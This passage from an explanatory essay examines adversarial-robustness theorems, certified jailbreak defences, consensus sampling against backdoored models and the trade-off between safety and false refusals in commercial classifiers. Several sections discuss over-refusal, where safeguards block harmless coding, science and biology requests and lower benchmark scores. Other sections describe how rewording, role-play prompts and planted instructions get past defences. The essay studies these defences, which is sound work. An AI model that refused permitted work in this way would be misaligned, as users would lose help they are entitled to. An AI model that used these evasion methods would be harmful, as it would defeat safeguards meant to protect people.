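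The continuity of the map in *Manifold of Failure* is similarly artificial. Munshi and colleagues state that prompts are discrete and that continuity comes only from the two ratings they assign to each prompt. Many different prompts can share the same ratings, and the map keeps only the worst one found in each cell. So a smooth score on the map does not imply that similar texts get similar answers.

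The trilemma paper also has two theorems that don't assume continuity. One adapts the theorem about scores to a finite sequence. If a reader changes "Who wrote the book?" into "Who killed the colonel?" one letter at a time, some version with a safe score must be next to one with a score at or above the threshold. The label has to change somewhere, so this is not a mistake, just as the point at 0.5 was not.

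The other theorem concerns wrappers on a finite set of prompts that leave safe prompts unchanged. Such a wrapper cannot be complete if it never gives two prompts the same rewrite. Suppose it turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *s*. It must also leave *s* unchanged, so both prompts become *s*. A complete wrapper therefore loses information about which prompt the user sent.

This loss is usually harmless in a safeguard. An assistant that gives the same refusal to "Who killed the colonel?" and "Was it the doctor?" is meant to discard the difference between them. Bhatt and colleagues agree that a complete defence works this way and that this isn't a fault. They add that any attack detector has to read the prompt before the wrapper changes it, which a developer can easily arrange.

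Images and audio are much closer to continuous than text is. The number of possible digital images is also finite, but a single step in a colour value is too small to see. Many chat products accept images, so ordinary users can supply nearly continuous input. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found images orders of magnitude easier than text to turn into attacks, because an attacker can adjust them gradually. A chain of invisible steps connects any harmless image to any dangerous one. If a model answers the first and refuses the last, then somewhere along the chain it must answer one image and refuse another that looks identical. This may be harmless if both are borderline cases, but it is a serious mistake if both are plainly dangerous. Whether that mistake occurs may depend more on the number of pixels than on the size of the steps.

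## Do high dimensions put a mistake close to every input?

In 2013, researchers described adversarial examples, which are barely altered images that fool a classifier. By 2018, several groups had proved that, under certain conditions, no classifier can avoid them when its inputs have enough dimensions. If the same were true of requests to a language model, almost any request the model refuses would have a close variant that it answers.

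The proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, a set with even a small share of the probability lies close to nearly all the rest.

### How rare errors can be close to most inputs

Suppose each input is a list of *n* independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a classifier gets one input in 1,000 wrong. To keep these errors as far as possible from other inputs, we can put them all behind a flat boundary. For example, the classifier might be wrong whenever the first number is above 3.09, which happens with probability 0.001. Half of all inputs have a first number above zero, so they are within 3.09 of an error.

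By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other arrangement keeps the errors further away. If errors have a probability *μ* below one half, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of

−Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

of an error, where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

A distance of 3.09 is short only when the number of dimensions, *n*, is large, because a typical input has a length of about √*n*. In one dimension 3.09 is a long way, but in 10,000 dimensions the typical length is 100 and two random inputs are about 141 apart. A change of 6.18 is enough to reach an error from 99.9 per cent of inputs. Making errors rarer helps little. If the classifier were wrong only once in a billion inputs, half of all inputs could still be within 6.00 of an error, which is less than twice the original distance.

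Random noise added to a photograph can follow a normal distribution, even though photographs themselves don't. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies of a photograph, where the noise in each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.1. The nearest error is then about 0.23 from the original. In CIFAR-10, whose small photographs have 3,072 colour values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but their nearest errors were at roughly the distances this calculation predicts, so we should expect nearby errors in these networks given how often they fail on noise.

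Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument to many other spaces in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. One of them resembles text. Each input has *n* separate parts, such as words, and the distance between two inputs is the number of parts that differ. If the parts are independent, a standard bound limits the share of inputs that are more than *k* changes away from an error to

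exp(−*k*²/*n*)/*μ*.

If a model errs on one in 1,000 inputs and each input has 10,000 words, changing 276 words is enough to reach an error from at least half of all inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an attacker can find such changes efficiently. But the bound assumes independent words, and the words of a real sentence depend heavily on one another. A text of independent words is gibberish both before and after the changes. The bound is also weak for short texts, since it allows 13 changes to a 20-word question, which practically makes it a new question.

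### Whether there are any errors to be near

These results assume a classifier that makes some errors. A classifier that makes none can exist even in high dimensions, as Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained networks to tell which of two spheres a point was on, in 500 dimensions. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3.

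A standard network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But an attacking program found errors on the inner sphere, on average 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any fixed error rate, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n* as the number of dimensions, *n*, grows.

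They then tried a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. When trained on a constant supply of new points, it separated the two spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples on them. When trained on only a million points, it got 325 of the 500 numbers that determine the ellipsoid's shape outside the correct range, and it had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

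The theorem therefore can't establish the existence claim, because it assumes that the classifier makes errors. It does show that a test of even 20 million randomly chosen inputs can miss errors that an attacker finds quickly. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that robustness would require better generalisation, but they don't consider robustness impossible.

### A theorem that includes perfect classifiers

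Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did without the assumption of errors in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* Their simplest theorem concerns the unit sphere, the set of all points at distance 1 from the centre of an *n*-dimensional space. It assumes that:

- the members of each class follow a probability density on the sphere, and the density of the class in question is nowhere more than *V* times that of a uniform distribution;
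- the classifier gives every point on the sphere exactly one label;
- it gives this class's label to at most half of the sphere.

Choose a random member of the class and any distance *ε* above zero. With probability at least

1 − *V*√(π/8) exp(−(*n* − 1)*ε*²/2),

either the classifier mislabels this member, or it gives a different label to some point within *ε*, measured along the sphere's surface.

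The proof starts with the points that have any other label, which cover at least half of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality implies that the region within *ε* of these points is at least as large as the region within *ε* of a half-sphere. The points more than *ε* away therefore make up at most √(π/8) exp(−(*n* − 1)*ε*²/2) of the sphere. The probability that a random member of the class is one of them is at most *V* times that fraction.

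If *n* is 10,001, *ε* is 0.1 and the class is spread evenly over the sphere, so that *V* is 1, the probability that a member of the class has no mistake within distance *ε* is about 10⁻²². This holds for every classifier that meets the conditions, however much data it was trained on.

However, a nearby input with a different label is not necessarily a mistake, because a small change to a text can change its correct label. The library's assistant should refuse "Who killed the colonel?" but answer "Who billed the colonel?", which differs by one letter. In work on images, researchers count any new label as a mistake because they assume that a change too small to see doesn't affect the correct label.

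*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a similar limit for pictures made by a generator, a program that turns a list of *d* random normal numbers into a picture. Suppose that changing the list by one unit of distance never changes the picture by more than *L*, and that no label covers more than half of the pictures. Then more than 80 per cent of pictures are within 2*L* of one with a different label. A typical list, treated as a vector, has length close to √*d*. If the pictures are scaled to about the same length, a change of 2*L* is relatively small when *d* is large and *L* is moderate.

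This limit leaves room for much better classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change of 10 per cent of a picture's length must be enough to alter the label of at least a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary networks they tested needed a change of only about 0.02 per cent, and a network trained on attacked pictures needed 0.2 per cent, so even the better network could be 50 times more robust before reaching the limit. Its weakness therefore has some other cause, unless the true limit is much lower than the calculated one.

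Later work has extended these results. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives limits on robustness for classifiers that make no errors on ordinary test inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of image network with random weights, but this is little evidence about what training can achieve.

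### Data that fill only a small part of the space

The factor *V* in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem accounts for classes that are bunched together. In the example with 10,001 dimensions, the guarantee disappears once *V* reaches about 10²². That much bunching is easy to reach in high dimensions. If points in a 10,000-dimensional cube stay within 99 per cent of each coordinate's range, they fill only 0.99^10,000 of the cube, or about 10⁻⁴⁴.

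Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) made this objection precise in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They call a class localised (their own word is "concentrated") if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most

*C* exp(−*an*),

where *C* and *a* are positive constants. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Localisation alone isn't enough, because two small regions can still touch. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

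In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether real pictures are localised. They measured the volume of a box around each class, aligned with the main directions in which its pictures vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the sides of the box were on average about 45 per cent as long as those of the whole space, which gave the box a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. At 96 by 96 pixels the sides were only about 5 per cent as long. Photographs of food and pictures made by AI gave similar results. The figures are rough, because the researchers had to create most of the pictures by rotating, cropping and filtering a smaller number of originals. But the boxes are so small that Shafahi and colleagues' formula no longer guarantees any adversarial examples.

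The researchers found that larger pictures were easier to attack, although their more localised classes might suggest they would be safer. They trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four training or defence methods, four picture sizes and three collections of pictures. They measured how much an attacker had to change the pictures to fool each network 90 per cent of the time. As the pictures grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network fell about 6-fold for pictures of food and more than 20-fold for AI-made pictures. Forcing the network to choose a particular wrong label took a larger change, but this also became easier as the pictures grew.

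This trend need not hold for every classifier. A network for large pictures could begin by averaging each block of neighbouring pixels into one. An attacker would then have to change the large picture by at least as much per pixel as the small one. The network would lose fine detail, but it would not become easier to fool as the pictures grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of neural networks explains their results.

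Shafahi and colleagues had already found that dimensions alone don't determine the limit. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the limit on robustness grows in step with the picture's length. CIFAR-10 photographs have slightly fewer dimensions than digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but classifiers trained on them were much easier to fool. The researchers call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

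If the data do fill the whole space, more examples solve only part of the problem. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) analysed this case in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. They assume that inputs occur everywhere in a *d*-dimensional cube with roughly even density, and that the probability of each label changes smoothly. In a typical case, the best achievable worst-case error, beyond what is unavoidable without an attacker, has two parts. One shrinks with the number of examples *N* as

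*N*^(−2/(2 + *d*)).

Halving this part takes 64 times as many examples in 10 dimensions and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many in 100. The other part is proportional to the largest change the attacker can make, and it remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. It comes from inputs so close to the boundary that the attacker can push them across. A wide enough gap between the classes would leave no such inputs.

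### What human vision suggests

Fawzi and colleagues' limits apply to any way of labelling pictures, including a person's. They point out that if people resist small changes, natural pictures cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs. People do seem to resist them, since the changes that fool networks generally don't fool people. The argument isn't conclusive, because the limits concern the size of a change, not its visibility, but it is a good reason to doubt that the theorems' assumptions hold for photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry, not a proof".

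Networks may be fragile because they assign each class a much broader range of inputs than a person would. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) note in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that when data vary in only a few directions within a high-dimensional space, many other directions lead away from the data. A network can learn to label the data correctly without learning how to label inputs that lie in those other directions. On this account, localised data make a robust classifier possible, but training on them provides little information about most of the space.

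Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured this difference in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each class, they adjusted images of random noise until a network assigned them to that class with more than 90 per cent confidence, then estimated the number of dimensions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the method. Most of the images that the network classified as cats looked like noise to a person. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the researchers call this mismatch exponential misalignment.

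If the region a network classifies as "cat" reaches almost everywhere, a picture of a dog will be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues tested this explanation on 18 networks of varying robustness to attack. The more robust networks had classes with fewer dimensions, and random images were further from those classes. The most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions per class. In a few of their narrowest classes, noise turned into a recognisable horse, dog or deer. These are correlations, so they don't prove that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust. But they suggest that the problem comes from what current networks learn, which better training might change.

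### From small changes to jailbreaks

The theorems about nearby errors count both false refusals and forbidden answers as errors. If the library's assistant wrongly refuses some harmless questions but never reveals a murderer, all its errors are false refusals. A theorem showing that most inputs are close to an error would then show only that they are close to a false refusal. Shafahi and colleagues note that when a classifier can answer "I don't know", an attacker can still push inputs into that category. But altering a question so that the assistant refuses it isn't a jailbreak.

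The results also concern typical inputs, and dangerous requests are rare. In the Gaussian example, 99.9 per cent of inputs are within 6.18 of an error. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, every dangerous request could be among the remaining 0.1 per cent. Only ordinary questions would then have errors nearby, and the people asking them have no use for those errors.

If dangerous requests were spread out like the Gaussian inputs and the model answered one in 1,000 of them, then by the theorem at least half would be close to one that it answers. An attacker whose request was refused might then need only a small edit, although that edit might change the meaning and get an answer to a different question. But nobody has shown that dangerous requests are spread out this way. People write mostly in grammatical sentences about a limited range of subjects, which suggests that their requests are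 localised too.

In the thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) argues that theory from computer vision is hard to transfer to language models because text is discrete and because a model writes its answer one token at a time. The thesis proves a limit on vulnerability only for attacks that make small, local changes. For other attacks, it relies on a statistical model fitted to data.

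Most jailbreaks change a request substantially, because an attacker can rewrite all of it. A model could therefore refuse every slightly altered version of a harmful request and still answer when the request is rewritten as a play. Certified defences guarantee only that changes below a set size won't alter a label, so they don't cover such rewriting.

This freedom to write any request weakens both the theorems and the objections to them. Attackers can write requests unlike any that ordinary users send, so it is little reassurance that ordinary requests are localised. Human vision offers little reassurance either, because a person who is never fooled by a few altered pixels may still believe a well-told lie.

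Salvatore and colleagues' account, in which networks' classes are too broad, may be more relevant because it concerns inputs far from the natural data. They suggest that, for any given next token, probably exponentially many gibberish sequences would lead a language model to predict it confidently. They did not test this, and a filter can block gibberish more easily than a plausible story. They also warn more broadly that making a language model behave well on all possible text may be even harder than making vision models robust.

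The theory of small changes matches practice most closely when a chat model accepts pictures, or when an attacker adds a short string to an otherwise unchanged question, as Kim and colleagues did to make models say "purple". Even then, the size of the change matters less than in computer vision, where researchers keep changes small so that a person would still give the picture its original label. An attacker who uploads a picture to a chatbot only has to get past its safeguards, and can change every pixel.

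## What a model gains by refusing more than is dangerous

An assistant that refuses every message never answers a dangerous request, but it is useless. A developer can make a useful model safer by having it refuse more harmless requests, but each further gain in safety tends to require more of these refusals than the last.

Suppose the library adds a safety classifier that scores each question, and the assistant refuses any question scoring above a threshold. Scores for harmless questions follow a bell curve centered on 0, and scores for spoilers follow one centered on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each month, readers send 100,000 harmless questions and 1,000 spoilers.

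| Threshold | Harmless questions refused | Spoilers answered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 159 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 23 |
| 1 | 15,866 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.03 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 causes about 16 extra refusals for each spoiler it prevents. Lowering it from 2 to 1 causes about 630, and from 1 to 0 about 26,000. A better classifier improves this tradeoff. If spoilers scored around 5 instead of 4, a threshold of 2 would let through 1.3 spoilers a month while refusing only 2,275 harmless questions.

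The table assumes readers phrase their spoilers in the usual ways. An attacker can keep rewording a question until it scores low, then send that version as often as they like. A guarantee against attackers therefore has to hold for requests unlike any in the training data.

### Refusing what the examples leave open

In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for classifiers that may abstain, which for a safeguard means refusing. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier on *n* labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about that classifier then takes *n* new honest requests and replaces as many as they like with their own. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and decides which requests to classify and which to reject.

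The method looks for a second rule that fits all the training examples, as the classifier does, but labels many requests in the new batch differently. It rejects the requests on which the two disagree, because the training examples don't settle which label is right. It repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a small share *ε* of the batch. The true rule also fits every training example, so if the classifier still mislabeled more than *ε* of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on those requests and the search would continue.

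With probability at least 1 − *δ*, both the share of the batch that the classifier gets wrong and the share of the original honest requests that it would reject are at most

√((2*d*/*n*) log₂(2*n*)) + (1/*n*) log₂(1/*δ*).

Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that pick out one interval on a line, *d* is 2. With a million examples and *δ* at 1 per cent, both shares are at most about 0.9 per cent, whatever the attacker sends.

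That limit still allows about 9,000 mistakes in a batch of a million, and an attacker may need only one. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the rules become more flexible. If *d* were a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, there would be no guarantee until *n* reached about 75 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes of rules, no method can do much better than this square-root rate.

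The method also needs the whole batch before it decides. If it judged each request on arrival, an attacker could find one request it gets wrong and repeat it until it filled nearly the whole batch. A chatbot has to answer at once, but its developer could run the method every evening and review the requests it rejects. The method also requires that the definition of danger stay the same between training and use, and that some available rule fit it perfectly. If the best rule is wrong about a share *η* of requests, as it must be when some requests are dual-use, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below √*η*, which is around one in 100 when *η* is one in 10,000.

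In simple cases, a learner can avoid all mistakes. Suppose harmless questions form an interval on a line, and the library has seen harmless ones from 0.2 to 0.6 and spoilers at 0.1 and 0.7. If the assistant answers only between 0.2 and 0.6, it never answers a spoiler, and the only harmless questions it refuses are those between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.7. But Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that learning even rectangles without any mistakes can take exponentially many examples.

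The limit on rejections protects only people whose requests resemble the training data. The system may reject nearly everything from someone who writes in a rare dialect. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejecting some groups more than others can itself do harm, and recommend collecting more varied training data in such cases.

### Answers that several models would give

A developer with several models can abstain for a different reason, namely that the models disagree. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least *s* out of *k* models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates how probable that answer is under every model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to

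(average of the *s* smallest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities).

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after *R* failed rounds it abstains.

Suppose two safe models each give a certain harmful answer with probability one in a million, while a third, corrupted model gives it half the time. In each round, the algorithm draws this answer about one time in six, almost always from the corrupted model. But it accepts only about six in a million of these draws, so each round has a one-in-a-million chance of returning the answer. In general, the risk of a harmful answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models.

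A larger *R* means fewer refusals but a weaker guarantee. How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. Kalai and colleagues calculate this overlap by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer and adding these up. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^*R*. Getting this limit below 1 per cent takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk. They proved that no other method achieves a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

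Because consensus sampling never has to recognise harm, it can work against answers whose danger no filter can detect, such as those in Ball and colleagues' theorem. In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round and on none with four. They deliberately made the test easy by having the corrupted source always give its own picture a probability of 1.

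The main obstacle in ordinary conversation is that two safe models can express the same thought in many ways. Their overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. It works better for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to improve the method by recording acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and using them to identify unsafe models.

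Another problem is that some jailbreaks work on many models at once. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, and a model counts as safe on a prompt only if it rarely gives a harmful answer to it. A single jailbreak can thus make all of those models unsafe together. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a particular model, than against jailbreaks of current models.

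### Certificates for small changes

Other defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's decision about a given input. Many of them adapt randomised smoothing, which researchers developed for images. The defender makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. A small change to the input can affect only a limited number of the copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

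For text, the noise can consist of hiding words. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep a random *k* of a prompt's *N* tokens in each copy and hide the others. If an attacker changes *r* tokens, the share of copies that contain none of the changes is

*P* = C(*N* − *r*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The classifier's vote on these copies stays the same. If it flagged a share *p* of the original copies, it must still flag at least *p* − (1 − *P*) of the new ones, so the majority survives whenever this figure is above one half.

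Suppose the classifier flags 95 per cent of the copies of a dangerous 100-token prompt when each copy shows 10 of the tokens. If an attacker changes five tokens, 42 per cent of copies contain at least one change, so the classifier still flags at least 53 per cent. With six changes, the guaranteed share falls below half, to 47 per cent, so the certificate covers only five changed tokens. If each copy showed 50 tokens, a single change would appear in half the copies, and the certificate would cover no changes.

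Security again reduces accuracy, because it is hard to judge a request from a tenth of its words. Cheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on prompts with hidden tokens to make it better at this. They report that the success rate of one kind of automated attack fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, and that the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3 per cent for defences that scramble characters.

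However, their paper prints a weaker condition for the certificate than the one above. It requires the winning side's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2*P*, but a majority is safe only if the lead exceeds 2 − 2*P*. Suppose each copy shows 40 of 100 tokens and the attacker changes one. *P* is then 0.6, and the printed condition accepts even a majority of 51 per cent, although the changed token appears in 40 per cent of the copies and could easily reverse the vote. Certified sizes calculated from the printed condition can therefore be too large. The error doesn't affect the measured success rates of attacks.

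Erase-and-Check, an earlier defence, has a simpler proof. It covers attacks that add up to *d* tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defence deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d*. It runs a filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so the defence catches the attack at least as reliably as the filter catches that prompt on its own. But a harmless prompt also has many chances to set off the filter. With *d* = 20, the filter checks 21 versions. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, the defence would refuse 19 per cent of harmless prompts. The versions are nearly identical, so the real figure should be lower.

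Another kind of certificate covers small changes to embeddings. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studied a classifier that updates a list of numbers as it reads each token. If each update shrinks earlier differences, small shifts in the embeddings have a limited effect however long the text is. Training the classifier to do this raised the certified share of toxic comments data from 41 to 59 per cent. The proof covers only a simple linear classifier, not the paper's jailbreak detector, and it is hard to translate a small shift in embeddings into a particular change of wording.

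### Where certificates stop

SmoothLLM scrambles random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. Its guarantee assumes that the attack depends on a string that stops working once enough of its characters change. This is true of many strings that programs find by trial and error. SmoothLLM's developers reported that scrambling 10 per cent of the characters cut the success rate of one such attack to below 1 per cent. A role-play prompt, however, means much the same with a few typing errors.

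In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested whether such defences stop rewordings that keep the meaning of a request. They tried 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without added defences, four models refused all 100 prompts, Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56.

| Defence | Average share of prompts that succeeded |
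|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% |
| Hiding words and having the model fill them in | 10.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 16.0% |
| Blocking text that looks statistically unusual | 11.5% |

The filter for unusual text flagged none of the prompts, because they all read like ordinary English, so it can't have changed any answers. Yet the success rate on Phi-4 was 11 per cent with the filter and 24 per cent without it. Differences of this size evidently arise by chance or from the way the researchers ran the tests. This casts doubt on their conclusion that SmoothLLM, which raised the rate from 24 to 38 per cent in their tests, made Phi-4 less safe. The small differences between averages in the table are also weak evidence of which defence is best.

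The results for Erase-and-Check fit the theory more clearly. Attacks succeeded equally often whether the researchers deleted the last 10, 30 or 50 per cent of each prompt. The filter flagged either every shortened version of a prompt or none of them. If the harmful meaning runs through the whole text, deleting the end doesn't uncover a plain harmful request.

The certificates cover only certain kinds of attack, so these results don't contradict them. But the results do show that the certificates don't cover jailbreaks that anyone can copy from a website. Pratap and colleagues did not adapt the prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

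### The safety margin in practice

Commercial safeguards offer no certificates. The two-stage system that protects Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, follows Anthropic's constitutional classifiers design, in which the developer trains a classifier from written rules about what to allow and block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends any conversation related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines it. The system combines both verdicts to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful conversations, on versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, and on new attacks that automated attackers invented during training.

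Using two stages saves computation. If the second classifier used a tenth as much computation as the main model and examined 5 per cent of conversations, it would add only 0.5 per cent to the average computation per conversation. But the second stage can catch only what the first passes on. If the detector passed on 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests and the classifier caught 99 per cent of those, the system would miss about 1.1 per cent of dangerous requests.

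The safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers also makes many jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless.

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its classifiers. After the report that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In biology, it began by blocking almost everything. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August, a retrained classifier led the system to divert about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

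That is close to the gain in the library example, where harmless refusals fell by 86 per cent when spoilers moved from 4 to 5 on the scale, and the number of spoilers answered stayed the same. But Anthropic gave no figures for missed requests before and after the change. It reported only that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better sorting and how much from accepting more risk.

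Fable 5.1 cut false alarms about cybersecurity by a further 60 per cent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this reduction to a policy change that lets the model look for flaws in source code. The safeguards still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic considers these searches more useful to attackers, because defenders usually have the source code. A developer can therefore reduce false refusals by narrowing what it counts as dangerous, without making the classifier more accurate.

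### What the refusals cost

The system card reports a direct measurement of the trade-off for the models without the classifiers. Anthropic sent each model harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects, in seven languages. It ran the test once with no system prompt and once with the system prompt from its Claude.ai chat service, which includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, without and with the prompt | Harmless requests refused, without and with the prompt |
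|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33%, 0.47% | 0%, 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06%, 0.46% | 0.01%, 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66%, 1.46% | 0.09%, 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33%, 0.80% | 0.59%, 1.54% |

For every model, the prompt reduced harmful answers and increased false refusals. With the prompt, Fable 5.1 gave one-eleventh as many harmful answers, and its rate of false refusals rose only slightly. But because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, a slight rise adds many false refusals. If 1,000 of every million requests on these subjects were harmful, the prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 false refusals. Anthropic also graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use while giving details that could make it safer.

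Anthropic sells the same model under two names with different safeguards, so benchmark scores show how its classifiers affect performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent with looser safeguards and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent with the standard ones. The programmer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and paddo points out that none concerned cybersecurity. The gap of 5.1 points is therefore an estimate of the performance lost to false refusals, but an uncertain one, because each score has a standard error of about two points and chance alone could account for much of the difference.

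Refusing more than is dangerous reduces a model's usefulness much more in some subjects than in others. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers found that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent of those the safeguards diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0 per cent, which implies that about 15 per cent of tasks were diverted. If Fable 5 would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, the safeguards lowered its overall score by less than one point.

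A false refusal loses the user much less help if the request is diverted to a weaker model, because the user still gets an answer. In the rule that weighs harm against lost help, *B* is then only the difference in value between the two models' answers, so a developer can set a wider margin. The harm that remains depends on what the weaker model can do and how easily an attacker can trick it. The loss may still be large for someone developing a drug. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Opus 5.

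The weaker model can also be less cautious. Anthropic reports in the system card, as quoted by paddo, that fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 "by itself would have refused". In one of the company's tests, attackers planted instructions in text that the model read, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an answer from the fallback model. So a safeguard that diverts requests instead of refusing them can still let a dangerous one through.

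### When no dangerous request gets through

A model with a cautious boundary misses no dangerous requests if every one that anyone could write falls on the refused side. In the library example, the bell curve for spoilers has no lower end, so only an assistant that refused everything would catch them all. But real scores don't have to follow a bell curve. If no spoiler could score below 1.5, a threshold just below 1.5 would catch every one, and the assistant would refuse about 6,700 of its 100,000 harmless questions. The assistant would still be useful, and the existence claim would be false for it.

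To establish such a minimum, the library would have to know how far a disguise can lower a score. If plain spoilers never score below 2.5 and no disguise can lower a score by more than one point, then disguised spoilers never score below 1.5, and the same threshold works. A certificate gives such a limit for changes to a few tokens, but nobody has proved one for every possible rewording. A wider margin helps against disguises that lower the score slightly, but not against one that makes a spoiler look like a question about the publication date.

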